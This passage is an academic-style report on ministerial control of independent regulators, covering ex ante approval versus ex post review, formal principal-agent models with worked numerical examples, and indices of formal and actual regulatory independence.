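# Ministerial control of independent specialist regulators: approval before action, review after it, and the proposed AI safety bodies

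## How ministers control a specialist regulator

A specialist regulator is a public body that has its own legal powers over one technical field and is staffed mainly by experts in it. Examples include Germany's Federal Cartel Office, which polices competition, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Political scientists class such bodies with central banks and constitutional courts as "non-majoritarian institutions". *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines these as governmental bodies that have their own specialised public authority and are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. Western European governments set up many such bodies from the 1980s onwards, and similar ones have now been proposed in Britain, Australia and the United States to oversee AI.

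Every government keeps some control over its specialist regulators, usually through powers held by a minister, such as approving new rules or choosing the regulator's head. "Minister" here also covers a US president or cabinet secretary and, for European Union agencies, the European Commission. This control is awkward to exercise because of the expertise gap, the difference between what the regulator knows about a decision and what the minister can find out. Ministers need specialist regulators largely because they can't easily close that gap themselves.

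### Why governments delegate

The obvious reason for ministers to give powers to specialist regulators is that few ministers can judge a drug trial or a reactor design themselves. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, accepts this as part of the explanation but doubts that it is enough. Elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and departments can hire consultants or keep experts in house. The need for expertise explains why a government employs experts, but not why it lets them decide and promises not to interfere.

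Majone's main answer is credible commitment. Suppose a water company is considering laying new pipes. The pipes are useless anywhere else, so the company cannot threaten to remove them once they are laid. A government with an election coming is then tempted to hold prices below the long-run cost of the service, which in effect confiscates the investment. The company foresees this and invests too little or not at all. A promise from the government does not help much, because the same government can break it. The promise is easier to believe if a regulator that does not face elections sets the prices. Majone cites economic historians who apply this argument to the United States, where nearly thirty states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. On their account, the states did so to stop cities from imposing rules so onerous that investors would stay away.

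A related motive is to limit the next government's control. A legislature cannot bind its successors, but it can leave them a body that is hard to take over. *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?* (Elgie and McMenamin, 2004) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that a group that fears losing power will insulate agencies from public authority in general, including its own, so that its opponents cannot control them later.

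Elgie and McMenamin tested all three motives on France's 34 independent administrative authorities, which range from a stock exchange commission to a council against doping in sport. They scored how much independence the law gave each one and ran a regression. Authorities had more legal independence in sectors that the state had opened to competition, as the commitment argument predicts, and in technically complex fields. Political uncertainty made no difference. But Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report a comparison of 16 European countries in which regulators tended to have more independence when political uncertainty was high. The wider comparison should probably count for more, since a single country may be a poor place to look for such an effect, though 16 countries is not many either.

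None of these motives explains why governments created the regulators when they did. Technical complexity and broken promises are much older than the wave of new regulators. Thatcher and Stone Sweet attribute part of the spread to governments copying one another. They also list shifting blame for unpopular decisions onto a regulator as a motive.

### Agent or trustee

Most of this literature uses principal-agent theory, which political scientists took from economics. A principal (the minister) hands a task to an agent (the regulator) who has its own aims and knows more about the job. These aims can be unselfish. Thatcher and Stone Sweet include the wish to make the best policy as the agent sees it, which may not be the policy the minister wants. They call the resulting difference in outcomes "agency loss", and the minister's controls are meant to reduce it.

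Each of those controls takes back some of the discretion that made delegation worthwhile. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define a regulator's "zone of discretion" as the sum of the powers it receives minus the sum of the instruments its principals can use to shape or annul the results. Neither sum can be measured, so the subtraction is figurative, but it helps explain why a regulator with sweeping powers whose minister can cancel any decision may have less discretion than one with modest powers that nobody can overrule. Control can also weaken a regulator's expertise. Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, argue that staff who expect their principals to impose a solution will wait for signals from above and have little reason to develop their own strategies.

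In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) argues that the principal-agent model does not fit cases where a government delegates in order to commit itself to a policy. He proposes a fiduciary principle instead. The regulator is then like the trustee of a family fund, who manages the money under the terms of the trust and does not take orders from the person who set it up. On this view, the government delegates to insulate decisions from the minister, so letting the minister reverse any decision at will would defeat the purpose.

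The two views imply different controls. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect a government that wants to limit its own future choices to delegate more power and keep weaker means of correcting its use afterwards. A government that wants expert help in an uncertain field can keep strong means of correction without defeating its purpose. In *Accountable to Whom and How?*, da Conceicao-Heldt (2016) adds that agents typically answer to supervisors through formal hierarchical or legal channels, while trustees answer mostly to peer organisations and to their public reputation.

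Legislators do not seem to follow this logic closely. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European legislation, separating powers that legislators gave the European Commission for credibility from those they gave it for efficiency. Contrary to the theory, statutory constraints were generally more associated with the powers given for credibility. Most national regulators are also far from being trustees. Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that ordinary legislation, a court ruling or sometimes just a ministerial order can undo their decisions, and that their money comes through annual budgets. The trustee view is more useful for identifying which controls would undermine a commitment than for describing the typical regulator.

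### The devices and what they demand

The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" need defining first, because sources use them differently. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, an American teaching text, classes White House review of draft regulations as ex post, because the agency has already acted when reviewers see the draft. Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* uses "ex ante" for the founding mandate, "ongoing" for the control that follows, and "ex post" for accountability after the fact. *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, a formal study of courts and legislators, calls review ex ante before a policy goes into operation and ex post afterwards.

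In this report, ex ante control acts before a decision takes legal effect, and ex post control acts after it. White House review of a draft rule is therefore ex ante. The distinction depends on legal effect because nobody has had to obey a rule before then, so changing it mostly means redrafting. Changing it later affects people who have already rearranged their affairs.

A minister who picks the regulator's head or sets its budget has a continuous influence that isn't tied to any particular decision. This is called standing control. Rittberger and colleagues give a good reason for treating it separately, which is that power over the people who decide can vary independently of power over what they decide. The European Medicines Agency is largely free to set its own priorities, but its political principals control its personnel fairly tightly. The reverse is true of the European Cybersecurity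 Competence Centre.

| Device | How it works | What the minister must know to use it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | | |
| Approval of rules or codes | A rule has no force until the minister signs it | What the rule would do, and what the realistic alternatives are |
| Veto | The minister can block a decision before it takes effect | Whether this decision is worse than no decision |
| Direction | The minister orders the regulator to do, change or stop something | The right course of action, in enough detail to write the order |
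| Statement of priorities | The minister sets out the aims the regulator must weigh | The government's own aims and roughly how they conflict in this field; little about single cases |
| **Ex post** | | |
| Reversal | The minister or legislature cancels or replaces a decision already in force | Whether the decision was wrong, and what undoing it will cost |
| Inquiry | An outside panel investigates a decision or a failure | That something may have gone wrong, and whom to put on the panel |
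| Audit | Auditors check spending, procedures or results | Which standards the auditors should apply |
| Reporting | The regulator publishes its reasons and answers questions | Enough to tell a real answer from an evasive one, with help from outside critics |
| Court review | A judge tests the decision against the law | Almost nothing; somebody else must know enough to sue |
| **Standing** | | |
| Appointment | The minister chooses the head or board | The candidates' competence and outlook |
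| Dismissal | The minister removes them, sometimes only for a cause that the law recognises | Whether bad results come from bad leadership or bad luck |
| Budget | The minister sets or proposes the regulator's funds | What the work costs, and which work a cut would stop |
| Amendment or abolition | The government changes the regulator's statute or repeals it | Whether the fault lies in the design of the body, and whether the votes are there |

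A direction to withdraw a licence already in force counts as reversal. The table includes court review because it constrains the regulator, although the minister does not run it. The minister may not control some of the other devices either. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that one institution may be able to quash a decision while another controls staffing and money, which makes it harder for either to get its way.

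Approval and direction require the most from the minister, and a minister who approves without understanding can do real damage. Majone made this complaint in a talk at the European Commission about how it worked with its scientific advisers. He said that the scientists' discretionary choices largely determined the later stages of a risk analysis, but the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices, so it was unclear who would take final responsibility if something went wrong. He preferred to have the head of the agency, typically a former scientist, answer for the whole process.

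Ministers need less technical knowledge to use standing controls, which may be why these controls are so powerful. Carrigan and Poole (2015) observe in *Structuring Regulators* that people usually associate independence with protection from dismissal, but that many consider self-funding more important, because a regulator funded by government appropriations remains subject to its overseers in practice. The usual alternative is to charge the regulated industry fees. Some fear that this leaves the regulator too close to the firms that pay it, though Carrigan and Poole found little evidence on this.

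Politicians rarely abolish independent bodies outright. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, studied courts, central banks, regulators and international bodies that had come under political attack, and found that most lost little of their autonomy. Politicians who wanted to rein them in often preferred to use powers they already had, or did not comply with them. The United States, for instance, tried to paralyse the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it, which required no change to the organisation's founding treaty.

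### One licence

A hypothetical Dam Safety Office has sixty engineers. A power company asks it for a licence to raise the water behind an old dam by three metres, and there is a town downstream. The engineers spend eight months on seepage and earthquake models. They decide to allow two metres if the company installs pressure sensors. The minister has thirty days to respond and one adviser with an engineering degree.

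One way the minister controls the regulator is by issuing a statement of priorities. Last year's statement put public safety above cheap electricity, and the engineers chose this dam's safety margin accordingly. The minister did not need to know about the dam to influence that choice.

If the law requires approval, the minister has to sign the draft licence or hold it up. With only one adviser, the minister is mostly deciding whether to trust the sixty engineers. A veto can stop the licence but cannot change its terms. A minister who believes that three metres would be safe gains nothing by vetoing a licence for two, because the company then gets no licence. If the Office had refused the application, a veto would have been no use. Only a direction can produce a three-metre licence, and the minister then has to choose the number and take responsibility for it.

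The licence takes effect on 1 June, and the company buys turbines and floods the land. In September a newspaper reports cracks in the dam. The minister now has three months of sensor readings that were not available in May, but reversing the decision means draining the reservoir and perhaps compensating the company. Reversal would also make other dam owners trust their licences less, which is the familiar commitment problem. If the dam had burst in August, a reversal in September would have been too late to prevent it.

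The other ex post devices use someone else's knowledge or time. Residents can sue, and a judge will check whether the Office followed its statute and considered their objections, but probably won't redo the seepage calculations. An inquiry can hire its own engineers, at some expense, to supply the expertise the minister lacks on this one dam. An audit of fifty licences might show that the Office has been skipping site visits. If the Office has to publish its reasoning, an engineer at a university may spot an error that the minister's adviser would have missed.

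The chief engineer's term ends in the spring, and the staff know that the minister makes the next appointment. A budget cut would not affect this licence but could reduce the inspections that its conditions depend on. If the minister decides that the whole licensing system is at fault, the remedy is a new statute. Standing powers also matter when there is no decision to review. If the Office had left the application undecided for three years, the minister would have had nothing to approve or reverse, and could only have ordered the Office to decide or put pressure on it through its leadership and budget.

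### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from political control that a regulator's statute gives it. Gilardi and Maggetti assess it by the head and board's terms of office, the regulator's legal relationship with politicians (including who may overturn its decisions), its finances and internal organisation, and its powers over the industry. De facto autonomy is how far a regulator decides for itself in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti call this "de facto independence" and include freedom from the regulated firms as well as from politicians. Researchers who measure the two across countries find a weak link between them.

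A regulator can be more or less independent in practice than it is formally. Busuioc interviewed directors and board members of European agencies, on whose boards the Commission generally has a single vote. One board member said that once the Commission announced its view, "the rest is dead", because most of the money came from the Commission. The interviews show that such steering happens, but not how common it is. By contrast, the German Federal Cartel Office became much more independent than its formal position warranted, according to Thatcher and Stone Sweet. The economics minister could still overrule it on mergers, and did so to let Daimler-Benz take over the aerospace firm MBB, a case Majone describes as rather exceptional.

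Benoît (2021), in *Independent Regulatory Agencies and Political-Administrative Relations in Contemporary European Democracies*, concludes that politicians are far from powerless over regulators, but that how far they use their powers to get their way is still largely an open question. This is partly because the same record can have opposite explanations. Suppose the Dam Safety Office sends the minister forty licences a year and the minister signs all forty. The minister may be unable to follow the engineering and sign whatever arrives, in which case the Office has almost complete autonomy. Or the engineers may have learned what the minister will refuse and never send it. Political scientists call this observational equivalence, and it is why Elgie and McMenamin scored the statutes' provisions and not the authorities' behaviour.

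## What formal models say about approval and review

A formal model is a mathematical description of a hypothetical minister and regulator, each with specified aims and knowledge. The modeller works out what each will do, then changes a rule, such as who may overrule whom, and compares the results. A model also avoids observational equivalence, because the modeller knows why the minister signs.

### Formal and real authority

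Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company, for example, but its top executives may run it. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less will usually do better to approve the subordinate's proposal, because an uninformed alternative could be far worse.

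Their model has a principal and an agent, who can stand for a minister and an agency. They face several possible projects that look alike at the start, and at least one would be very bad for each side. Both sides spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The minister succeeds with probability m and the agency with probability a. A minister who succeeds picks the best project from the minister's point of view, which is worth B. A minister who fails signs whatever the agency proposes. On average, the agency's favourite gives the minister only a share s of B, so s measures how far the two agree. Leaving out the cost of the minister's own inquiries, a minister with the power to overrule can expect:

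m·B + (1 − m)·a·s·B

Without that power, an informed agency gets its way, and the minister's knowledge matters only when the agency has found nothing:

a·s·B + (1 − a)·m·B

The difference between the two is m·a·(1 − s)·B. The right to overrule is therefore worth something only when both sides are informed and disagree. Suppose the agency understands nine matters in ten, the minister understands one in ten, and the agency's preferred option gives the minister 70% of the best possible value. The right to overrule is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × B, or 2.7% of B.

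This calculation holds effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole's main point is that effort depends on who has the final say. The agency's research is wasted whenever an informed minister decides anyway, so the more the minister investigates, the less the agency does. If the minister gives up the right to overrule, the agency works harder. In the example, the minister would do equally well with or without that right if giving it up raised the agency's chance of success from 90% to 94.5% and left the minister's own chance unchanged.

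A power to overrule can also reduce what the agency tells the minister. Suppose the agency knows something that would make the minister's inquiries easier. If their aims differ a lot, an agency that the minister can overrule will withhold the information, because a better-informed minister will overrule it more often. An independent agency has no such reason to withhold it. The power of approval may therefore widen the expertise gap that makes approval hard to use. When their aims are close, the power can have the opposite effect.

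Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agency. A boss who oversees many units has little time for each and ends up endorsing some poor projects. Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is even desirable, because a boss who is too busy to meddle can believably promise not to. If the boss can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and every day of investigation delays the benefits, the boss stops investigating sooner when the decision has a short useful life. An agency whose favourite project would displease the boss may therefore be tempted to submit it late, though a late submission can itself arouse suspicion.

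Information can also flow downwards. *The institutional foundations of the power to persuade*, by Prato and Turner, starts from the observation that US presidents' formal authority often doesn't give them real influence over the officials who carry out policy. In the paper's theory, the president can shape what those officials know through legitimate channels and covert interference.

Aghion and Tirole briefly consider an arrangement close to ex post control, in which the agent acts without permission and the boss evaluates the project later. The boss can stop the project, but doing so causes some loss, so the boss does it only when a lot is at stake. The agent has more initiative than under prior approval and less than under full delegation.

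### One decision in numbers

The following example, invented for this report, compares approval with later reversal. Its elements are common in the literature.

An agency has to set a safety limit, x. The existing limit is x = 0. The minister's ideal limit is w, which depends on technical facts and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the agency sees w. The minister's loss is (x − w)², so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The agency is more cautious than the minister and wants x = w + 0.3.

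A minister who saw x and knew about the 0.3 could subtract to find w. Suppose the minister can't do this because the draft arrives as several hundred pages of technical conditions.

**A minister who decides alone** knows nothing about w, so the best choice is x = 0, the middle of the range. The loss is w², which averages 1/3, or 0.333.

If the agency decides alone, it sets x = w + 0.3, and the minister loses 0.3² = 0.09 every time. This is far less than the minister would lose by deciding in ignorance, which would be the better choice only if the agency's bias exceeded about 0.58.

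**The minister has a veto and always knows w.** A veto restores x = 0, with a loss of w². The minister uses it when w² is less than 0.09, so when w is between −0.3 and 0.3. This happens in 30% of cases, with an average loss of 0.03. In the other 70% the minister signs, and the loss is 0.09. The overall average loss is 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.072. Even with perfect knowledge, the veto reduces the average loss by only 0.018, a fifth of the loss under full delegation, because it can only restore the old limit.

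If a minister with a veto learns w only one time in ten, the minister approves the other nine times, because the expected loss is 0.09 from approving and 0.333 from vetoing. The veto then reduces the expected loss by only 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018.

**The minister can reverse the decision later.** By then the results are coming in, and the minister learns w nine times in ten. Reversal restores x = 0 but adds 0.05 in compensation and disruption. It is worthwhile only if w² + 0.05 is less than 0.09, which means w is between −0.2 and 0.2, as it is in 20% of cases. In those cases w² averages 0.0133, so each reversal gains an average of 0.09 − 0.05 − 0.0133 = 0.0267. Averaged over all cases, the saving is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.0267 = 0.0048.

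| Arrangement | How often the minister knows w | Average loss | Saving compared with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister decides alone | Never | 0.3333 | None; 0.2433 worse |
| Full delegation | Never | 0.0900 | – |
| Veto | Always | 0.0720 | 0.0180 |
| Veto | 1 time in 10 | 0.0882 | 0.0018 |
| Later reversal at a cost of 0.05 | 9 times in 10 | 0.0852 | 0.0048 |

Reversal saves more than twice as much as the realistic veto, despite the loss it causes, because the minister knows much more by the time it is available. It remains better until that loss reaches about 0.069. The veto would do equally well if the minister understood a little over a quarter of the drafts instead of a tenth.

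A power to write the correct limit into the rule would be worth more at either stage. A minister who could order x = w whenever w was known would save 0.009 beforehand or 0.036 afterwards. Both figures require the minister to know w exactly, which is a demanding assumption for someone with one technical adviser.

So far the agency has always proposed exactly what it wants. A shrewder agency would trim some proposals so that they survive a check. If the minister always knows w, this agency never sends a proposal that the minister would reject, so the record contains no vetoes, but the minister's average loss is still 0.072. If the minister knows w one time in ten, the agency trims a proposal only when it has to give up little, and the veto's saving rises from 0.0018 to about 0.0042. Most of that saving comes from trimmed proposals rather than from vetoes. If the agency anticipates later reversal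 in the same way, the saving from reversal rises to about 0.0053, which is still more than the veto's, but by a much smaller margin than before.

### When the harm cannot be undone

These calculations assume that a reversal undoes the whole effect of a bad decision, at a fixed loss of 0.05. But some of the harm has often happened before the reversal. Suppose a third of it has, and the agency again proposes exactly what it wants. Reversal then recovers only two-thirds of the difference between 0.09 and w², which exceeds the 0.05 loss only when w is between about −0.12 and 0.12. The saving drops from 0.0048 to 0.0007, well below the 0.0018 from the veto.

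The two powers are equally useful when about 23% of the harm comes before the minister can act. Reversal becomes worthless when that share reaches four-ninths, or 44%, because even in the best case it could then save only five-ninths of 0.09, which is exactly the 0.05 lost by reversing. The minister then has no reason to reverse, even knowing precisely what went wrong.

The veto acts before any harm is done, so its saving stays at 0.0018 throughout, which is only 2% of the loss under full delegation. Irreversible harm makes early control more necessary but does not make the minister better at it. For the veto to work better, either the minister has to learn more before signing or the decision has to take effect in stages. A dam regulator could allow one extra metre of water this year and decide on the second metre after the sensors have run through a winter. By then the minister would have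 some of the knowledge that normally comes too late, and most of the possible harm would still be avoidable.

### How review changes what the expert proposes

Trimming helped the minister in the example, but anticipating review can also lead an expert to make worse choices. Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, model an expert who recommends a policy to an overseer with different aims. The overseer can only accept or reject it. Patty and Turner call this ex post review, but in this report's terms it is ex ante control, because the recommendation has no legal force until the overseer accepts it.

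In their model, the expert knows that the overseer will judge the recommendation, and in some situations this gives the expert an incentive to choose a policy that they call pathological. This depends on how closely the two sides' aims match, how much the decision matters and how uncertain the right policy is. When it happens, review can make the expert less accountable to the overseer's wishes, and the overseer may have reason to stop reviewing altogether.

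*Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* (Turner 2022) models in detail one way this can happen. Only the agency knows whether a problem is absent, moderate or severe, and it wants to match its policy to the problem. The overseer always wants a weaker policy than the agency does, and can either uphold the agency's choice or overturn it, which means no new policy. The agency dislikes being overturned. It also decides whether to work carefully, which takes more effort but makes the policy's results more predictable.

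A numerical example that fits Turner's conditions shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agency's ideal policy is 0 for no problem, 1 for a moderate one and 1.5 for a severe one, and the overseer always wants 0.6 less. For a moderate problem the overseer's ideal is 0.4, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so the overseer will overturn an honest proposal of 1. For a severe problem its ideal is 0.9, which is closer to 1.5 than to 0, so a proposal of 1.5 survives. An agency with a moderate problem will therefore exaggerate and treat it as severe, because it then misses its own target by only 0.5, whereas doing nothing would miss by 1.

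The overseer knows that the agency may be doing this. But if severe problems are common enough compared with moderate ones (roughly seven to three with these numbers), overturning every proposal of 1.5 would be worse. So when the problem is moderate, the overseer ends up with a policy of 1.5, which is 1.1 away from what it wanted. The honest policy would have been only 0.6 away, but the agency doesn't propose it because the overseer would reject it.

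Suppose the overseer can see only how carefully the agency worked, and upholds or overturns the policy on that basis. The agency then gains nothing by distorting the policy, so it matches the policy to the facts. If the overseer upholds careful work and overturns careless work, the agency also has a strong reason to be careful. In the example, the overseer does better under this procedural review than by judging the policy itself, provided the agency works equally hard in both cases.

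A weakness of procedural review is that the agency follows its own aims every time. Review also gives the agency no reason to work carefully if the overseer disagrees so strongly that it would overturn even careful work, or if it would uphold anything.

Judging substance is sometimes the better choice, too. When a severe problem calls for more than twice the policy that a moderate one does, the agency would rather do nothing about a moderate problem than exaggerate it. Its inaction is still a distortion, but it suits the overseer, who preferred no policy in those cases. Turner finds that procedural review is then better for the overseer only if it makes an otherwise careless agency careful, and if the overseer benefits enough from that care.

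Anticipation of review can also help people other than the reviewer. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models a legislature that delegates to an agency, with an executive who has different aims and can review what the agency does. This review can leave both the legislature and the executive better off than delegation without it, partly because the agency, in trying to avoid the executive's intervention, may propose policies that the legislature likes. Together, these models largely undermine both the general claim that more review means more control and the opposite claim that review of experts always backfires.

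### When the overseer sees only part of the work

In Turner's model, the overseer can see how hard the agency worked. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, ask what happens when the overseer can't see some of the work. They have in mind American courts and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major draft regulations. A court can check that an agency compiled a full record and answered objections, but may judge the agency's science poorly. The White House office is good at reading cost-benefit studies but may be bad at weighing harms that are hard to express in money.

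In their model, the agency decides whether to propose a rule and how much effort to put into visible and hidden work. Both kinds of work improve the rule, with diminishing returns, and both burden the agency. The overseer also wants good rules but is less keen on new regulation than the agency. The overseer guesses the rule's quality from the visible work, and its only power is to block the rule.

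If the overseer is easy to satisfy, the agency does what it would have done anyway. A more demanding overseer forces the agency to do more of the work the overseer can see. The agency then does less of the work the overseer can't see, because each further hour of effort is harder than the last. For instance, it writes a longer cost-benefit study and spends less time talking to the people who will have to comply. The rule is still better than it would have been without an overseer, but the agency could have produced an even better one in the same number of hours by dividing them differently.

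If the overseer demands still more, the agency proposes nothing, sometimes even when both sides would prefer some possible rule to the status quo. Such a rule needs work that the overseer can't see, and the agency can't credibly promise to do it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that the agency never loses, and sometimes gains, when it reveals work that nobody could otherwise see, since it can then satisfy the overseer with fewer hours. They therefore favour making overseers more expert, or making disclosure easier for agencies, over forcing agencies to disclose.

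This seems to contradict Aghion and Tirole, whose subordinate withholds information. The results differ partly because Aghion and Tirole's boss can use the information to choose a different project, while Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's overseer can only block. That overseer will accept any rule it considers at least as good as the status quo, so knowing more does not allow it to demand more. The kind of information also differs, since Aghion and Tirole's model is about the merits of projects and the other is about effort. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator will be more open with a minister who has only a veto than with one who can issue directions.

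Whether a veto of this kind serves the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish slack, where the agency does not work hard enough, from drift, where its goals differ from the public's.

If the problem is slack, the agency agrees with the public about how much regulation is desirable but puts in too little effort. The public then benefits from an overseer who is more sceptical of regulation than the public is, because the agency has to write better rules to get them past the overseer. The benefit ends when the overseer is so sceptical that the agency stops proposing rules.

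If the problem is drift, the agency works hard but wants more regulation than the public does. When the overseer's demands constrain the agency, it does just enough to make the rule as good as the status quo in the overseer's eyes. If the public sees the status quo the same way, it gains nothing from the rule and loses the other useful work the agency's staff could have done. The public would do at least as well by leaving the agency alone or by banning the regulation.

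A veto is thus a better remedy for laziness than for disagreement. The numerical example also supports this, since the agency's only fault there was that it wanted something different, and a perfectly informed veto recovered just a fifth of the loss.

### Discretion as the reward for learning

The models so far take the regulator's staff as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why anyone would take the job and become an expert at it. Much of what a good official knows, such as the details of one policy field or an agency's records system, is worth little in any other job. Once the official has learned it, the employer can dismiss the official or ignore the advice. The official is in a similar position to the water company deciding whether to lay pipes it can never move, except that the official invests in knowledge.

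The model has a legislature and an official who may serve for two periods. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. By the second period, jobs elsewhere pay better than the government does. The legislature cannot offer a bonus for expertise, but it can set the official's discretion, which is the range of policies, from −D to D, that the official may choose from.

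Slackers never learn the job, because they don't value discretion, and they leave when better-paid work becomes available. Zealots do value discretion, and will learn and stay if they expect enough of it. The legislature gives none to an official it knows is uninformed, because it could choose the policy just as well itself. It generally gives an intermediate amount to a newcomer, who may or may not become an expert, and at least as much to an experienced expert.

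The model has only two possible outcomes. In one, officials learn nothing, follow instructions and soon leave. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", zealots become experts, stay, and bend policy towards their own preferences. Nobody has a reason to become a neutral expert who faithfully carries out the legislature's wishes. The legislature may reasonably prefer officials who learn nothing, for example when a field involves little uncertainty or when the zealots' views are too far from its own.

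Officials put more effort into gaining expertise when they are more likely to keep their posts, because they cannot use the promised freedom once they are removed. Better government pay also helps to keep experts. Less obviously, a larger supply of zealots weakens each one's incentive to stay, since a zealot who leaves can expect a successor to do the work.

Gailmard and Patty write about legislatures, but a minister's power to refuse approval also limits the regulator's discretion, so it should have a similar effect on learning. The earlier example left out this effect, which could be large. An agency that had stopped learning about w would set x = 0.3 every time, and the minister's average loss would be about 0.42, compared with 0.09 when the agency knows w. If a veto made the agency just two percentage points less likely to know w, the minister's average loss would rise by about 0.006.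 That increase is larger than the reduction the veto brings when the minister learns w one time in ten, even with a shrewd agency that trims its proposals.

This argument applies only to knowledge that is mainly useful inside the job. People will acquire skills that other employers want however much discretion the government gives them, although they are then harder to keep. The argument is also limited because Gailmard and Patty rule out punishing an official for bad results, which is one of the main purposes of a power of dismissal.

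### What models can and cannot show

Formal models are good at refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Turner's model of an exaggerating agency shows that an extra power of review can leave a minister with less control than before. Models also show which facts to look for. The case for approval over later review depends less on the number of powers on paper than on how often the minister understands a draft, how much more the minister will know later, and how much of the harm comes before the review.

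The models cannot supply those facts. The example's one-in-ten chance that the minister understands a draft is invented, and the ranking of the veto and later reversal depends on it. If the minister understood three drafts in ten, the veto would save 0.0054 and would do better than later reversal, at least when the agency does not trim its proposals. Algebra cannot show whether a real minister understands closer to one draft in ten or three.

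A more serious limitation is that in Aghion and Tirole's model, and in Gailmard and Patty's, an expert either learns the truth exactly or knows that it has learned nothing. Neither model allows for an agency that is confident but wrong. The possibility of such errors is one of the main reasons for wanting an outside check on experts, so these two models probably understate the value of review. Most of the models here also consider only one power at a time. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's overseer has no influence over budgets or the agency's structure, while an American president who reviews a draft rule has several other ways to put pressure on the agency.

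Testing the models requires a measure of real authority, which Aghion and Tirole admit is hard to find. They suggest using questionnaires, asking who benefits from the decisions, and looking at which people in an organisation others try to win over. Researchers could also count how often the boss overrules the subordinate, but Aghion and Tirole warn that they would have to correct the count for proposals that subordinates hold back.

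## Cross-country measures of formal and actual independence

To test the formal models on real regulators, researchers need to measure both formal and actual independence. Formal independence is fairly easy to measure because statutes are public. To measure actual independence, researchers mostly rely on indirect signs, such as how long agency heads keep their jobs.

### From statute to score

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) built the index that most of the later studies use or adapt. Gilardi sent regulators' officials a questionnaire about their statutes and scored each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, a four-year term scores 0.4, and no fixed term scores 0. The 21 items fall into five equally weighted groups.

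For example, suppose the hypothetical Dam Safety Office's statute contains the provisions below, and that the items within each group count equally.

| Group | Provisions, with the score for each | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); the minister appoints (0); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); one renewal (0.50); no requirement that the head be independent (0) | 0.46 |
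| Board | Four-year terms (0.40); the cabinet appoints (0.25); no rules on dismissal (0.33); no rules on other posts (0); unlimited renewals (0); no requirement that members be independent (0) | 0.16 |
| Government and parliament | The law declares the Office independent (1); annual report to the government for information (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); the cabinet can overturn decisions in limited circumstances (0.33) | 0.67 |
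| Money and organisation | Fees plus a government grant (0.50); joint control of the budget (0.33); the Office decides its own structure (1) and staffing (1) | 0.71 |
| Regulatory powers | The Office alone decides (1) | 1.00 |
| **Index** | | **0.60** |

A score of 0.60 is high. In the version of the data that Gilardi and Maggetti present, the median is 0.46 and three-quarters of regulators score 0.60 or lower.

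If parliament amended the law so that the minister had to sign every licence, a coder would probably treat this as a power that the agency shares with the government, which scores 0.25 instead of 1, and the index would fall to 0.45. If parliament instead let the cabinet overturn any decision for any reason, the index would fall only to 0.58. The scoring therefore makes approval look far more damaging to independence than unlimited reversal. This difference comes from how Gilardi grouped the items (powers are a whole group, while overturning is one of four items in its group), not from evidence about the two devices. An agency with perfect marks on everything else would still score 0.95 if the government could cancel all its decisions.

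Gilardi scored the formal independence of 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors: telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment. In 23 cases a ministry regulated the sector itself and scored 0. The average was 0.41, or about 0.52 without the ministries, and the highest score was 0.83.

Telecoms and electricity regulators scored about twice as high on average as regulators of food, medicines and the environment. This fits the credible commitment argument, but the two groups overlap considerably. For example, Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69, well above Spain's electricity regulator at 0.44.

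Formal independence also rose with political uncertainty, but only up to a point. Gilardi argues that where parties alternate very quickly, a government that limits its successor's control over regulators will soon return to office under the same limits. Regulators also had less independence in countries with many "veto players", the parties and institutions that must agree before policy can change. Where change is already difficult, governments have less need for an independent regulator to make their promises believable.

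These measures cover formal independence, which is what governments write into law. Gilardi left open whether it guarantees real independence or is just a ceremony that makes policy look legitimate.

### What happens to agency heads

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tried to answer that question by looking at the careers of agency heads. They collected dates for 321 chief executives of 87 agencies, in the same countries and sectors, and calculated two figures for each agency. Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years that a head serves. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of agency head. Greece's financial markets regulator, for example, went through five changes of government, and the new government replaced the entire board after one of them. Hanretty and Koop put the two figures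 on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher number means more independence.

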